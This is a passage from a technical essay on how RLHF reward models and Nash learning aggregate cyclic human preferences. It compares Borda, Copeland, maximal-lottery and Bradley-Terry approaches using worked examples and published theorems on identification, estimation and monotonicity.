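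Under the lottery, an answer can appear less often because more annotators prefer it. If P(A,B) rose from 0.8 to 0.84 and nothing else changed, A's win total would rise to 1.24, but its share of the lottery would fall from 11.1% to 10.2%. This is hard to explain to annotators.

### Nash Learning from Human Feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues applied this game to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). They trained a preference model that reads two answers together and estimates P(a,b). They then looked for a language model whose answers, by that estimate, win at least half the time against those of any other model. If both players use this language model, neither can gain by switching to another, so the game is at a Nash equilibrium. For a single prompt with a finite list of answers, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

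As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty of weight τ keeps the trained model close to the starting model. At equilibrium, the probability of an answer a is proportional to

μ(a) exp(P(a,π)/τ),

where μ(a) is its probability under the starting model and P(a,π) is the probability that it beats an answer from the trained model itself. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, the example works out as follows:

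| Penalty weight τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 19% | 67% |
| none | 11% | 22% | 67% |

With a strong penalty, the model stays close to the even mixture it started from. An answer's win rate against the model is then almost equal to the answer's Borda score, so A comes first. The two approaches disagree on this example only when the penalty is weak, so results about the maximal lottery may have little relevance to a system trained with a strong penalty.

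Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium suits diverse annotators better and is less sensitive to who they are. In their example, three types of people in nearly equal numbers produce a cycle. As the numbers shift, the equilibrium keeps choosing each answer about a third of the time, while the highest-scoring answer switches suddenly. The equilibrium is stable when the cycle is nearly even, but it can change suddenly when two answers are nearly tied. In the example of twenty annotators, if support for C over A dropped from 51% to 49%, A would become a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium would go from choosing C 83% of the time to never choosing it.

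Finding the equilibrium is also difficult because two models trained against each other can keep moving around the cycle without settling. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the model against a blend of its current and starting versions. They prove that it converges to the penalised equilibrium when each answer's probability can vary freely. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that another algorithm converges to the equilibrium without a penalty. After an initial phase, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability. Without ties, this excludes any prompt with a Condorcet winner or an answer that loses to all the rest.

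### Tests and guarantees

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) compared RLHF with the game-based method on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The model was trained on 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population to name a favourite colour out of three. When the population's preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the model trained with the game-based method gave each colour about a third of the time. The model trained with RLHF answered green every time, although the data gave no basis for preferring it.

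In another population, three of five people ranked blue first, red second and green third, and the other two ranked red first, green second and blue third. RLHF learned to answer red, and the game-based method learned to answer blue, the Condorcet winner. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue. These results confirm the theory for three one-word answers with known preferences. They don't show that real prompts produce cycles, or that people would prefer the resulting systems.

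Nash learning also has a guarantee about average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each annotator follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, where β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the method's own average utility, in the worst case. For large β, distortion is at most about β/2 for Nash learning and at least about β for RLHF without a drift penalty. With a penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β or have no limit, depending on which pairs the annotators compare. Halpern and colleagues report that no method can guarantee distortion below about β/2 if each annotator makes only one comparison. These bounds are a good reason to prefer Nash learning's lottery if the worst case is the main concern, but they don't show which method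 does better on typical prompts.

The lottery also depends on the payoff. If the players received log odds instead of P(a,b) − 1/2, the shares in the example would be 10%, 20% and 70%. If they received only 1 for a majority and −1 for a minority, each answer would get a third. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) gives exact conditions on the payoff under which the lottery still selects Condorcet winners and chooses only from the group of answers that beats all outsiders. Many payoffs meet these conditions, so these properties don't require precise estimates of P(a,b). But the preference model must treat the two answers symmetrically, and several current models don't guarantee this.

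### Mixing answers is not proportional representation

Liu and colleagues see the lottery as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it produces at least three different answers when there is no Condorcet winner. They model at least three annotators who each draw a ranking at random, with a weight on each answer that makes it more or less likely to rank high. They prove that if the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero and the chance of a cycle tends to one as the number of answers grows.

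However, these cycles come from using a small panel. In the whole population, the probability of ranking a above b is a's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry model. When the weights are unequal, most of the population prefers the answer with the higher weight in each pair, so the majority preferences can't form a cycle. The theorem shows only that the majority preferences of a few annotators will often form cycles over a long list of comparable answers.

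The lottery also doesn't choose answers in proportion to how many annotators prefer them. Of the twenty annotators, eight rank A first, three rank B first and nine rank C first, yet the lottery picks B twice as often as A. When there are only two answers and annotators split 60:40, it always picks the majority's answer. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth payoff makes the equilibrium reproduce preference probabilities exactly.

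*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that a system that lets users choose among k outputs can be designed to win with probability k/(k + 1) against any rival's single output. Drawing k samples from the Nash equilibrium doesn't always achieve this. If 51% of users prefer one answer to the only alternative, all k samples are that answer, and the other 49% never see the one they prefer.

### The money pump

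One defence of a single score is that cyclic preferences are mistakes, so a model shouldn't reproduce them. The usual argument for this is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and owns B. She pays a cent to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. She now has what she started with and is three cents poorer, although each swap gave her something she preferred to what she had.

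One reply is that she can look ahead. Suppose there are at most three offers and refusing one ends the series. She can foresee that if she accepts C, she will then swap it for B, so accepting the second swap would leave her with B and less money. She prefers A to that, so she pays once for A and stops. Another reply is that she can resolve never to buy back something she has traded away. These replies show that a cycle alone doesn't force anyone to lose money, but they don't settle whether cyclic preferences are irrational, because philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps to exploit people who plan ahead.

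The argument applies differently to the twenty annotators, none of whom has cyclic preferences. If they jointly owned B and voted on each swap, the swaps would pass by 16 to 4, 12 to 8 and 11 to 9, and they too would end up with B and less money. The problem comes from deciding each swap by majority vote, so no annotator's preferences need correcting. An assistant would have the same problem if it kept revising a draft into whatever most people preferred to the current version. A system that draws one answer from the maximal lottery and stops would avoid this problem, although if it drew A, most of the annotators would still want to exchange it for C.

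Even if a cycle is a mistake, the money-pump argument doesn't show which preference to change. The Bradley-Terry fit lowers all three majorities by 15 percentage points, to 65% for A over B, 40% for B over C and 45% for C over A, which reverses the last two. The fit makes these changes because it preserves each option's win total, and the money-pump argument gives no reason to preserve those totals.

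### The case for the Borda ranking

The better defence of A is that it is a compromise. Only four of the twenty annotators rank A last, while eight rank B last and eight rank C last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and they report the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. Whether this is a fault surely depends on the prompt, since a compromise seems right for a summary of a political dispute but wrong for a poem.

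Borda also responds to the size of majorities in a way that people can follow, since an answer's total never falls when more people prefer it. But the choice between two answers depends on what else is on the list. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, notes that Borda satisfies a weaker form of independence. The choice can't switch from one answer to the other unless some annotator changes their order or the number of answers ranked between them. This condition treats the number of answers in between as evidence of how strongly someone prefers one to the other.

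That evidence is poor when a language model generates the list. If the example had two more copies of C, with judges split evenly between copies, A's average win rate would fall to 50% and C's would be 51.25%, so C would come first. The maximal lottery would still give A 1/9, B 2/9 and the copies of C 2/3 in total. But exact copies are easy to remove, and Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery too, no matter how close they are.

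A developer may also want the same question to get the same answer every time so that, for example, two patients with the same symptoms get the same advice. This is a reason to avoid lotteries, but it doesn't necessarily favor Borda, because other rules also give a consistent answer. One such rule chooses the answer whose worst defeat is smallest. Here it always chooses C, which loses to B with 55% against it, while A loses to C with 60% against it and B loses to A with 80% against it.

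### When reward modelling respects majorities

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well in practice even though it can rank a Condorcet winner below another answer. They attribute its success to developers usually paying for only one label per comparison. They prove that if exactly one annotator compares each pair of answers to each prompt, reward modelling ranks any Condorcet winner first. If the majority preferences rank all the answers without a cycle, reward modelling recovers the full ranking.

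The result follows from the Borda ranking. With one label per pair, every observed preference rate is 0 or 1, so an answer's win total is the number of answers it beat. This is the Copeland rule. Among n answers, a Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins and every other answer has fewer. (As with any unanimous preference, a penalty has to keep the winner's score finite.)

The weakness is that each "majority" in the theorem is the opinion of one annotator. Suppose one of the twenty annotators is chosen at random to label each pair in the example, independently of the other pairs. The three labels form a cycle 30% of the time. In the other 70%, one answer wins both its comparisons and gets the top score. That answer is A in 32% of all cases, C in 27% and B in 11%. The theorem holds each time, but the annotators as a group have no Condorcet winner.

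Collecting only one label per pair can also miss a Condorcet winner that does exist. If 60% of people prefer one answer to each of eight others, eight independent labels all favour it only 1.7% of the time. A reward model is also trained on single labels for many similar pairs across prompts, and if it can't tell the pairs apart, it learns something close to the average of their labels. These averages are no longer 0 or 1, so the Borda ranking and its reversals can return. In the colour experiment, where many simulated people labelled the same pairs, RLHF ranked the Condorcet winner second.

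Xiao and colleagues also propose collecting several labels per pair and training only on the majority label. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule for the annotators as a group, so their Condorcet winner ranks first. This method needs more labels and treats a 55% majority the same as an 80% majority. It also doesn't resolve cycles of three answers. In the example, each answer wins one comparison, so all three get the same score.

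These results let each answer's score vary freely. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, reports that if the score must be linear in an answer's features, a Bradley-Terry fit can violate even a unanimous preference. Suppose the features are detail and polish, and four answers have these values:

| Answer | Detail | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0.1 |
| X | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | −1 |
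| Z | 3 | 1 |

Sixty percent of annotators give detail a weight of 1 and forty percent give it −1, while everyone gives polish a weight of 0.1. All of them prefer W to X. On every other pair, 60% prefer the more detailed answer. Fitting all six pairs equally gives detail a weight of 0.19 and polish a weight of −0.06, so X scores higher than W. Fitting pushes the score gaps of all the 60:40 pairs toward the same size, although their gaps in detail range from 1 to 3. A negative weight on polish makes the score gaps more similar by narrowing the one between Z and X and widening the one between Y and X. Micha describes another rule, based on Copeland, that uses linear scores and respects both unanimous preferences and majority orders.

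Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that even for models as flexible as neural networks, a nearly minimal training loss doesn't guarantee the right order. Their proof uses two answers so similar that every network in the class gives them almost the same score. A network that gives them equal scores then has nearly the lowest possible loss, yet it fails to rank the better one first. Ranking such similar answers in the wrong order usually does little harm, but it could matter if they differ by a wrong digit in a dose.

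## What a more general score would have to prove

A model that covers majority cycles has to give up at least one of a single number per answer, an increasing link between scores and preferences, and exact representation. If each answer gets several numbers, or each pair of answers gets its own, there may be no highest-scoring answer, so the developer needs another rule for choosing. If the link can be any function, a higher score no longer means a better answer, and the developer has to explain what it does mean. If the score only approximates the preferences, the developer has to state what it approximates.

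Adding a number for each pair of answers doesn't always allow a score to represent cyclic preferences. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that in moderate utility, and in the weaker form whose divisor can be any positive number, the majority still prefers the answer with the higher score. The added number allows cycles only if it can change which answer wins.

Any proposed extension must then meet five requirements. It should rule out some preferences (content). The data should determine its scores, apart from changes that make no difference (identification). With more data, the fit should approach a stated target that doesn't depend on which pairs the developer sampled (estimation). The scores should respond sensibly to people's choices even when answers share parameters, as they do in a neural network (good behaviour). There should also be a stated guarantee for decisions made using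 the scores (decision).

### Content: ruling out some preferences

Unrestricted links and pair scores rule out nothing, whereas moderate utility rules out a good deal but is still broad. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists several standard models of noisy choice as special cases of it, including nested logit and Tversky's elimination by aspects.

The patterns of majorities that a vector pair score rules out depend on its number of dimensions. Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) study this in *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, ignoring the sizes of the majorities. A two-dimensional score can produce any pattern except those that contain a cycle of three items and a fourth item that either beats all three or loses to all three.

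Reversing the direction of an item's vector reverses all its comparisons. If we reverse every vector in the plane that points below the horizontal, all the vectors lie in one half of the plane, where their angles give a ranking. So two dimensions can produce exactly the patterns that come from taking a ranking, choosing a group of items, and reversing every comparison between a member of the group and a non-member.

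Four answers have 64 possible patterns of majorities without ties. Rankings can produce 24 of them, and two-dimensional vectors can produce 48. With ten answers, the vectors can produce only about five patterns in a million, though that is still about fifty times as many as rankings can. Rajkumar and colleagues also show that the number of dimensions needed for some patterns among n answers grows at least in proportion to √n, so any fixed number of dimensions excludes some patterns once there are enough answers.

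Three answers are too few to test such a model, because two-dimensional vectors can give them any pair scores. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proposes a model in which each item has three scores and wins a comparison if it is ahead on at least two after noise is added. Three items are too few to test this model as well, because it can match any preference probabilities among them.

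### Identification: what the choices determine

Bradley-Terry scores are unique up to a constant in each connected part of the comparison graph. That settles which scores describe the choices, but not what people value. In Xing's account, choices also depend on attention and defaults. For any values v and any attention levels, one can fit the data exactly by setting

default(a,b) = L(a,b) − attention(a,b) × (v(a) − v(b)).

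All three rows below exactly reproduce preferences of 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C.

| Values of A, B, C | Attention on A–B, B–C, A–C | Defaults on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.55 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0.09, 0.85, 0.11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.85, 1.85, 3.10 |

In the last row, C is the best answer and A the worst, but people choose the other way because of their defaults. If we rule out defaults, the majorities determine the order of the values but not the size of the gaps between them, as the first two rows show.

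More labels don't help separate the value gap, attention and default. Xing calculates the Fisher information in a label, which measures how precisely it determines the model's parameters, and finds that the matrix for these three has rank one. Each label gives information about only one combination of them, the log odds, so a million labels on the same pair would only estimate the log odds more precisely. A larger network or a prior over values has the same problem, because all the explanations predict the same choices.

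Low attention also makes labels less informative, even when we know how low it is. Suppose two answers differ in value by 1 and we want to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound is 4 labels if attention is 1 and 325 if it is 0.1.

A pair score doesn't solve this problem, because it also reflects the effects of attention and defaults. If it fits better than a Bradley-Terry score, it describes people's choices better, but it may be no better a guide to what they would choose on reflection. To separate preferences from attention and defaults, developers need evidence beyond the choices themselves. For example, swapping the answers' positions on the screen would reveal a default towards one side.

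Moderate utility has its own identification problem, because both the score and the distance can vary. If we fix the link as the logistic curve and fit the same three preferences, the distance for each pair is its gap in score divided by its log odds, and the only remaining constraint is the triangle inequality. This allows A's lead over B to be anything from about an eighth of B's lead over C to nearly eight times as much. The choices therefore determine the order of the scores but only loosely constrain their spacing.

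If each answer has a vector, people's choices determine the pair score for every pair they compared, but the vectors can still be rotated without changing those scores. If the vectors have few dimensions, those scores can also determine the scores of other pairs. In two dimensions, the condition on any four answers lets us predict one of their six comparisons from the other five, much as Bradley-Terry lets us predict one of the three comparisons among three answers from the other two. Makhijani and Ugander point out that an unrestricted pair score gives no basis for predicting a pair that nobody has compared.

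### Estimation: reaching a target that doesn't depend on sampling

When no exact Bradley-Terry score exists, the fitted scores depend on how often judges compare each pair. The same can happen with a more general model, because maximum likelihood training finds the member of the model class closest to the judges' probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it was sampled. The weights stop mattering only if the class contains the true preferences. So a developer has to show that the class is large enough to contain them and small enough to learn.

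Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, prove such a result for a class that includes vector pair scores. They put the log odds of all n items in a table and limit its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, to C × n. This keeps the table close to one that a few dimensions could produce, without fixing the number of dimensions in advance. If p is the rate at which pairs are compared, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities is, with high probability, at most a constant times

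C / √(pn).

The average covers all pairs, including those nobody compared. If the number of items quadruples while p and C stay the same, the bound halves. Lee and Chen also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The theorem needs every pair of items to have roughly the same chance, p, of being compared, though the paper reports that a version with a different rate holds without this condition. With n items, p must also be at least of order log(n)/n, which means each item is compared with on the order of log n others. In reward-model data, an answer is usually compared with only one other. The result therefore suits leaderboards, or a study of many answers to one prompt, much better than ordinary preference datasets.

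A theorem by Makhijani and Ugander seems at first to rule out what Lee and Chen do. It implies that if each item has its own parameters and the training loss on a comparison is convex in them, the model can't produce a majority cycle. (With a convex loss, training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.) To see why, suppose the model has A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each with probability above 1/2. Then the loss on each result is below log 2. The three winners' parameters have the same average as the three losers', because A, B and C each win once and lose once. By convexity, the loss at this average point is also below log 2. But there the model is comparing two items with identical parameters, so the probability must be 1/2 and the loss exactly log 2, which is a contradiction.

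Lee and Chen avoid the theorem because their parameters are the entries of the pair table, and their problem is convex in those entries. If a developer trains vectors directly, the loss isn't convex. This may not be much of a drawback in practice, since the loss of a Bradley-Terry reward model isn't convex in the weights of a deep network either.

A class of models can rule out many patterns of preference and still be impossible to learn. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under moderate stochastic transitivity, the worst-case error doesn't shrink as items are added. In one such case, the items are numbered from best to worst and every pair ties, except that an odd-numbered item may beat a later even-numbered one. Any item between two such items ties with one of them, so moderate transitivity requires only that the first beat the second with a probability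 of at least 1/2. About a quarter of all pairs can then take any value from 1/2 to 1 independently of the rest, and observing some of them reveals nothing about the others. Replacing the ties with suitable tiny leads gives the same result for the stricter condition that moderate utility requires. A distance computed from the answers' features might avoid this problem, but the developer would then have to defend the choice of features.

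The problem disappears under strong transitivity. Makhijani and Ugander cite an estimator by Chatterjee whose average squared error is at most a constant times n^(−1/3), where n is the number of items, so the bound halves when n is eight times as large.

### Good behaviour when answers share parameters

If each answer has its own free score and judges compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks a above b whenever all annotators have consistent rankings and put a above b. With scores that are linear in features, it can fail to, as in the example of detail and polish. Micha and coauthors show that the failure isn't specific to the logistic loss. They consider two requirements:

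- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers a to b, the scores rank a above b.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some linear score produces a ranking that agrees with every majority, the fit returns that ranking.

They prove that every reasonable convex loss violates both, even when annotators supply complete rankings. In an example adapted from their proof, six answers each have two features, depth and warmth. Sixty percent of annotators give depth a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 4, while the other forty percent give depth a weight of −1 and ignore warmth.

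| Answer | Depth | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, but the fitted score ranks C higher. The fitted score also violates majority consistency, because the larger group's weights would give a linear score that agrees with every majority.

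The fit gives depth a weight of 0.22 and warmth a weight of 0.09, but C′ would need warmth to have more than twice the weight of depth. As with detail and polish, the 60:40 pairs dominate the fit. The unanimous pair has little influence because its two answers have almost the same features.

Micha and coauthors prove that training on majority labels restores majority consistency. However, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality with linear scores. Sometimes the majorities form a ranking that no linear score can produce, so the rule has to go against some majority. Because it treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% majority, it may go against a unanimous preference.

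Their rule based on Copeland meets both requirements. It chooses only among rankings that some linear score can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the answer that beats the most others by majority, out of those that can come first in such a ranking, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. With the six answers above, this returns the larger group's ranking. The rule needs good estimates of the majority preference on every pair and of which preferences are unanimous. It returns only an order, so a developer who trains a system with a drift penalty would still have to choose the gaps between scores.

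Another reasonable demand is that choosing an answer should help it. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, study what happens when a developer adds one more comparison, in which y beats z. Their results cover Bradley-Terry reward models and also Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that the gap between y's score and z's score grows, at least for a comparison with a tiny weight and a fit at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. To first order, the change in the gap is

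weight × pull × gᵀ H⁻¹ g.

Here g is the gradient of the gap with respect to the parameters, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the pull is how strongly the new comparison favours a larger gap. All the factors are positive. If the loss is convex, as with linear scores and a suitable penalty on the parameters, the result also holds for comparisons of any weight.

But y's own score can fall. Suppose a score is one weight times an answer's length. The chosen answer y has length 1, the rejected answer z has length 2, and a third answer has length 0. Training on the comparison lowers the weight, say from −0.5 to −1. Then y's score falls from −0.5 to −1 and z's falls from −1 to −2, so the gap grows as expected. If the model produces each answer with probability proportional to exp(score), the probability of y drops from 31% to 24% and that of z from 19% to 9%. The probability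 of the third answer, which nobody judged, rises from 51% to 67%.

Bareilles and colleagues give conditions that exclude this. A small training step on the comparison raises y's score if the gradient of y's score and the gradient of the gap have a positive inner product. In the example these gradients are 1 and −1, so the condition fails. If each answer's score can change independently, y gains on every other answer, so its probability can't fall. For fully trained models with shared parameters, their condition is roughly that nudging an answer upwards raises its own score at least as much as any other answer's. They consider this condition highly unlikely to hold for a language model because there are so many possible answers.

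They also trained six Llama models with DPO. Individual training steps sometimes lowered the score of the chosen answer or raised the score of the rejected one. This confirms that real models don't satisfy the stronger forms of monotonicity, though it doesn't show how much harm results.

The theorem about gaps should extend to pair scores. Its algebra doesn't require the gap to be a difference between two scores, so s(y,z) could replace it. Extending it to vectors would first require dealing with the rotations that leave the loss unchanged. There seem to be no results on Pareto optimality for vectors with shared parameters. The known guarantee for moderate utility is about the preferences themselves and doesn't cover what a trained network would learn. If everyone prefers a corrected answer to the original, moderate transitivity implies that the corrected one does at least as well against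 any third answer. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proves a lemma of this kind.

### Decision: a guarantee for the choice

If a score with an increasing link or a moderate utility model represents the preferences, no majority prefers another answer to the one with the highest score. If a Bradley-Terry model fits only inexactly, but all pairs are sampled equally and each answer's score can vary freely, the top answer has the highest average win rate, though a majority may prefer another answer to it. For preferences without a global ranking, Lee and Chen suggest a similar target, an item's average strength against a stated set of opponents. Under conditions they specify, their method identifies the top k items by this measure.

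With pair scores of any kind, the developer can draw from the maximal lottery, which wins at least half the time against any answer. If every estimated probability is within ε of the true one, the lottery calculated from the estimates still wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time.

The condition concerns every pair, but Lee and Chen's main theorem bounds an average error. Suppose a model of 100 answers is exactly right except on one pair, where it predicts that a beats b 55% of the time and the truth is 15%. The root-mean-square error over all pairs is 0.6 percentage points. But if the model also predicts that a beats every other answer, the lottery always picks a, even though 85% of people prefer b. Lee and Chen describe an additional step that controls the error on every pair, but it requires assuming that a small number of dimensions describes the preferences exactly.

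### Order consistency, a weaker aim

Sun and colleagues set a weaker aim, which they call order consistency. It requires only that a score order answers by their true utilities. Nobody observes true utilities, so in practice they aim for agreement with annotators. They assume that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the difference in utility is larger.

They prove that high agreement with annotators implies a mostly correct order, but only under strict conditions. For instance, if the model agrees with 99.75% of labels, and annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on 95% of pairs, the theorem guarantees the correct order on 70% of pairs. The theorem applies only if agreement exceeds 85%. By the earlier rough estimate for OpenAI's labelers, no model could reach that threshold, because it could agree with at most about 84% of their labels.

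Sun and colleagues also offer a simpler method, which trains a classifier to predict whether a single answer was the chosen one and uses the classifier's log odds as the score. If each answer's score can be set independently, this ranks answers by how often they won, which is the Borda order when judges compare all pairs equally often. So it can rank an answer above one that most judges prefer to it, in the same cases as a Bradley-Terry fit.

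Mohri and Zhong showed that a model with nearly minimal loss can still put answers in the wrong order. They prove that a guarantee returns if the preferred answer has to lead by a fixed margin. But a fixed margin also forces the model to separate answers that mean nearly the same thing, so they make the margin depend on how different the answers are.

Both proposals presuppose that a correct order exists. If annotators tend to choose the answer with the higher utility, the majorities follow the utilities and can't cycle. With Condorcet's three annotators, any ranking matches at most 5/9 of their choices, and ABC, BCA and CAB all reach that figure, so maximising agreement doesn't single out one order. A score for pairs of answers could match 2/3 of the choices.

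A developer could still ask for the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities. Finding it is computationally hard in general. For majorities that two-dimensional vectors can produce, Rajkumar and colleagues show that a developer can find it by sorting the items once, trying each item as the starting point while keeping the circular order, and choosing the best result. If the majorities cycle, even this ranking contradicts at least one of them.

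### How the models compare

In the table, vector pair scores have a fixed number of dimensions. The column on good behaviour concerns models whose answers share parameters. "Open" means there seems to be neither a proof nor a counterexample.

| Model | Content | Identification | Estimation | Good behaviour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Proved | Proved, up to added constants | Proved if an exact score exists, refuted otherwise | Refuted for linear scores | Proved for win rates under equal sampling with free scores, refuted for majorities |
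| Increasing-link scores | Proved | Proved for the order, refuted for the gaps if the link is free | Proved under strong transitivity | Refuted for linear scores with a convex loss, open if the link is learned | Proved if the score is exact |
| Moderate utility | Proved | Proved for the order, refuted for the gaps | Refuted if the distance is free | Open | Proved if the score is exact |
| Vector pair scores | Proved | Proved for compared pairs, refuted for individual coordinates | Proved for a fixed set of items with enough comparisons | Open | Proved if the error is small on every pair |
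| Unrestricted pairwise models | Refuted | Proved for compared pairs, refuted for the rest | Refuted for pairs never compared | Open | Proved if the error is small on every pair |
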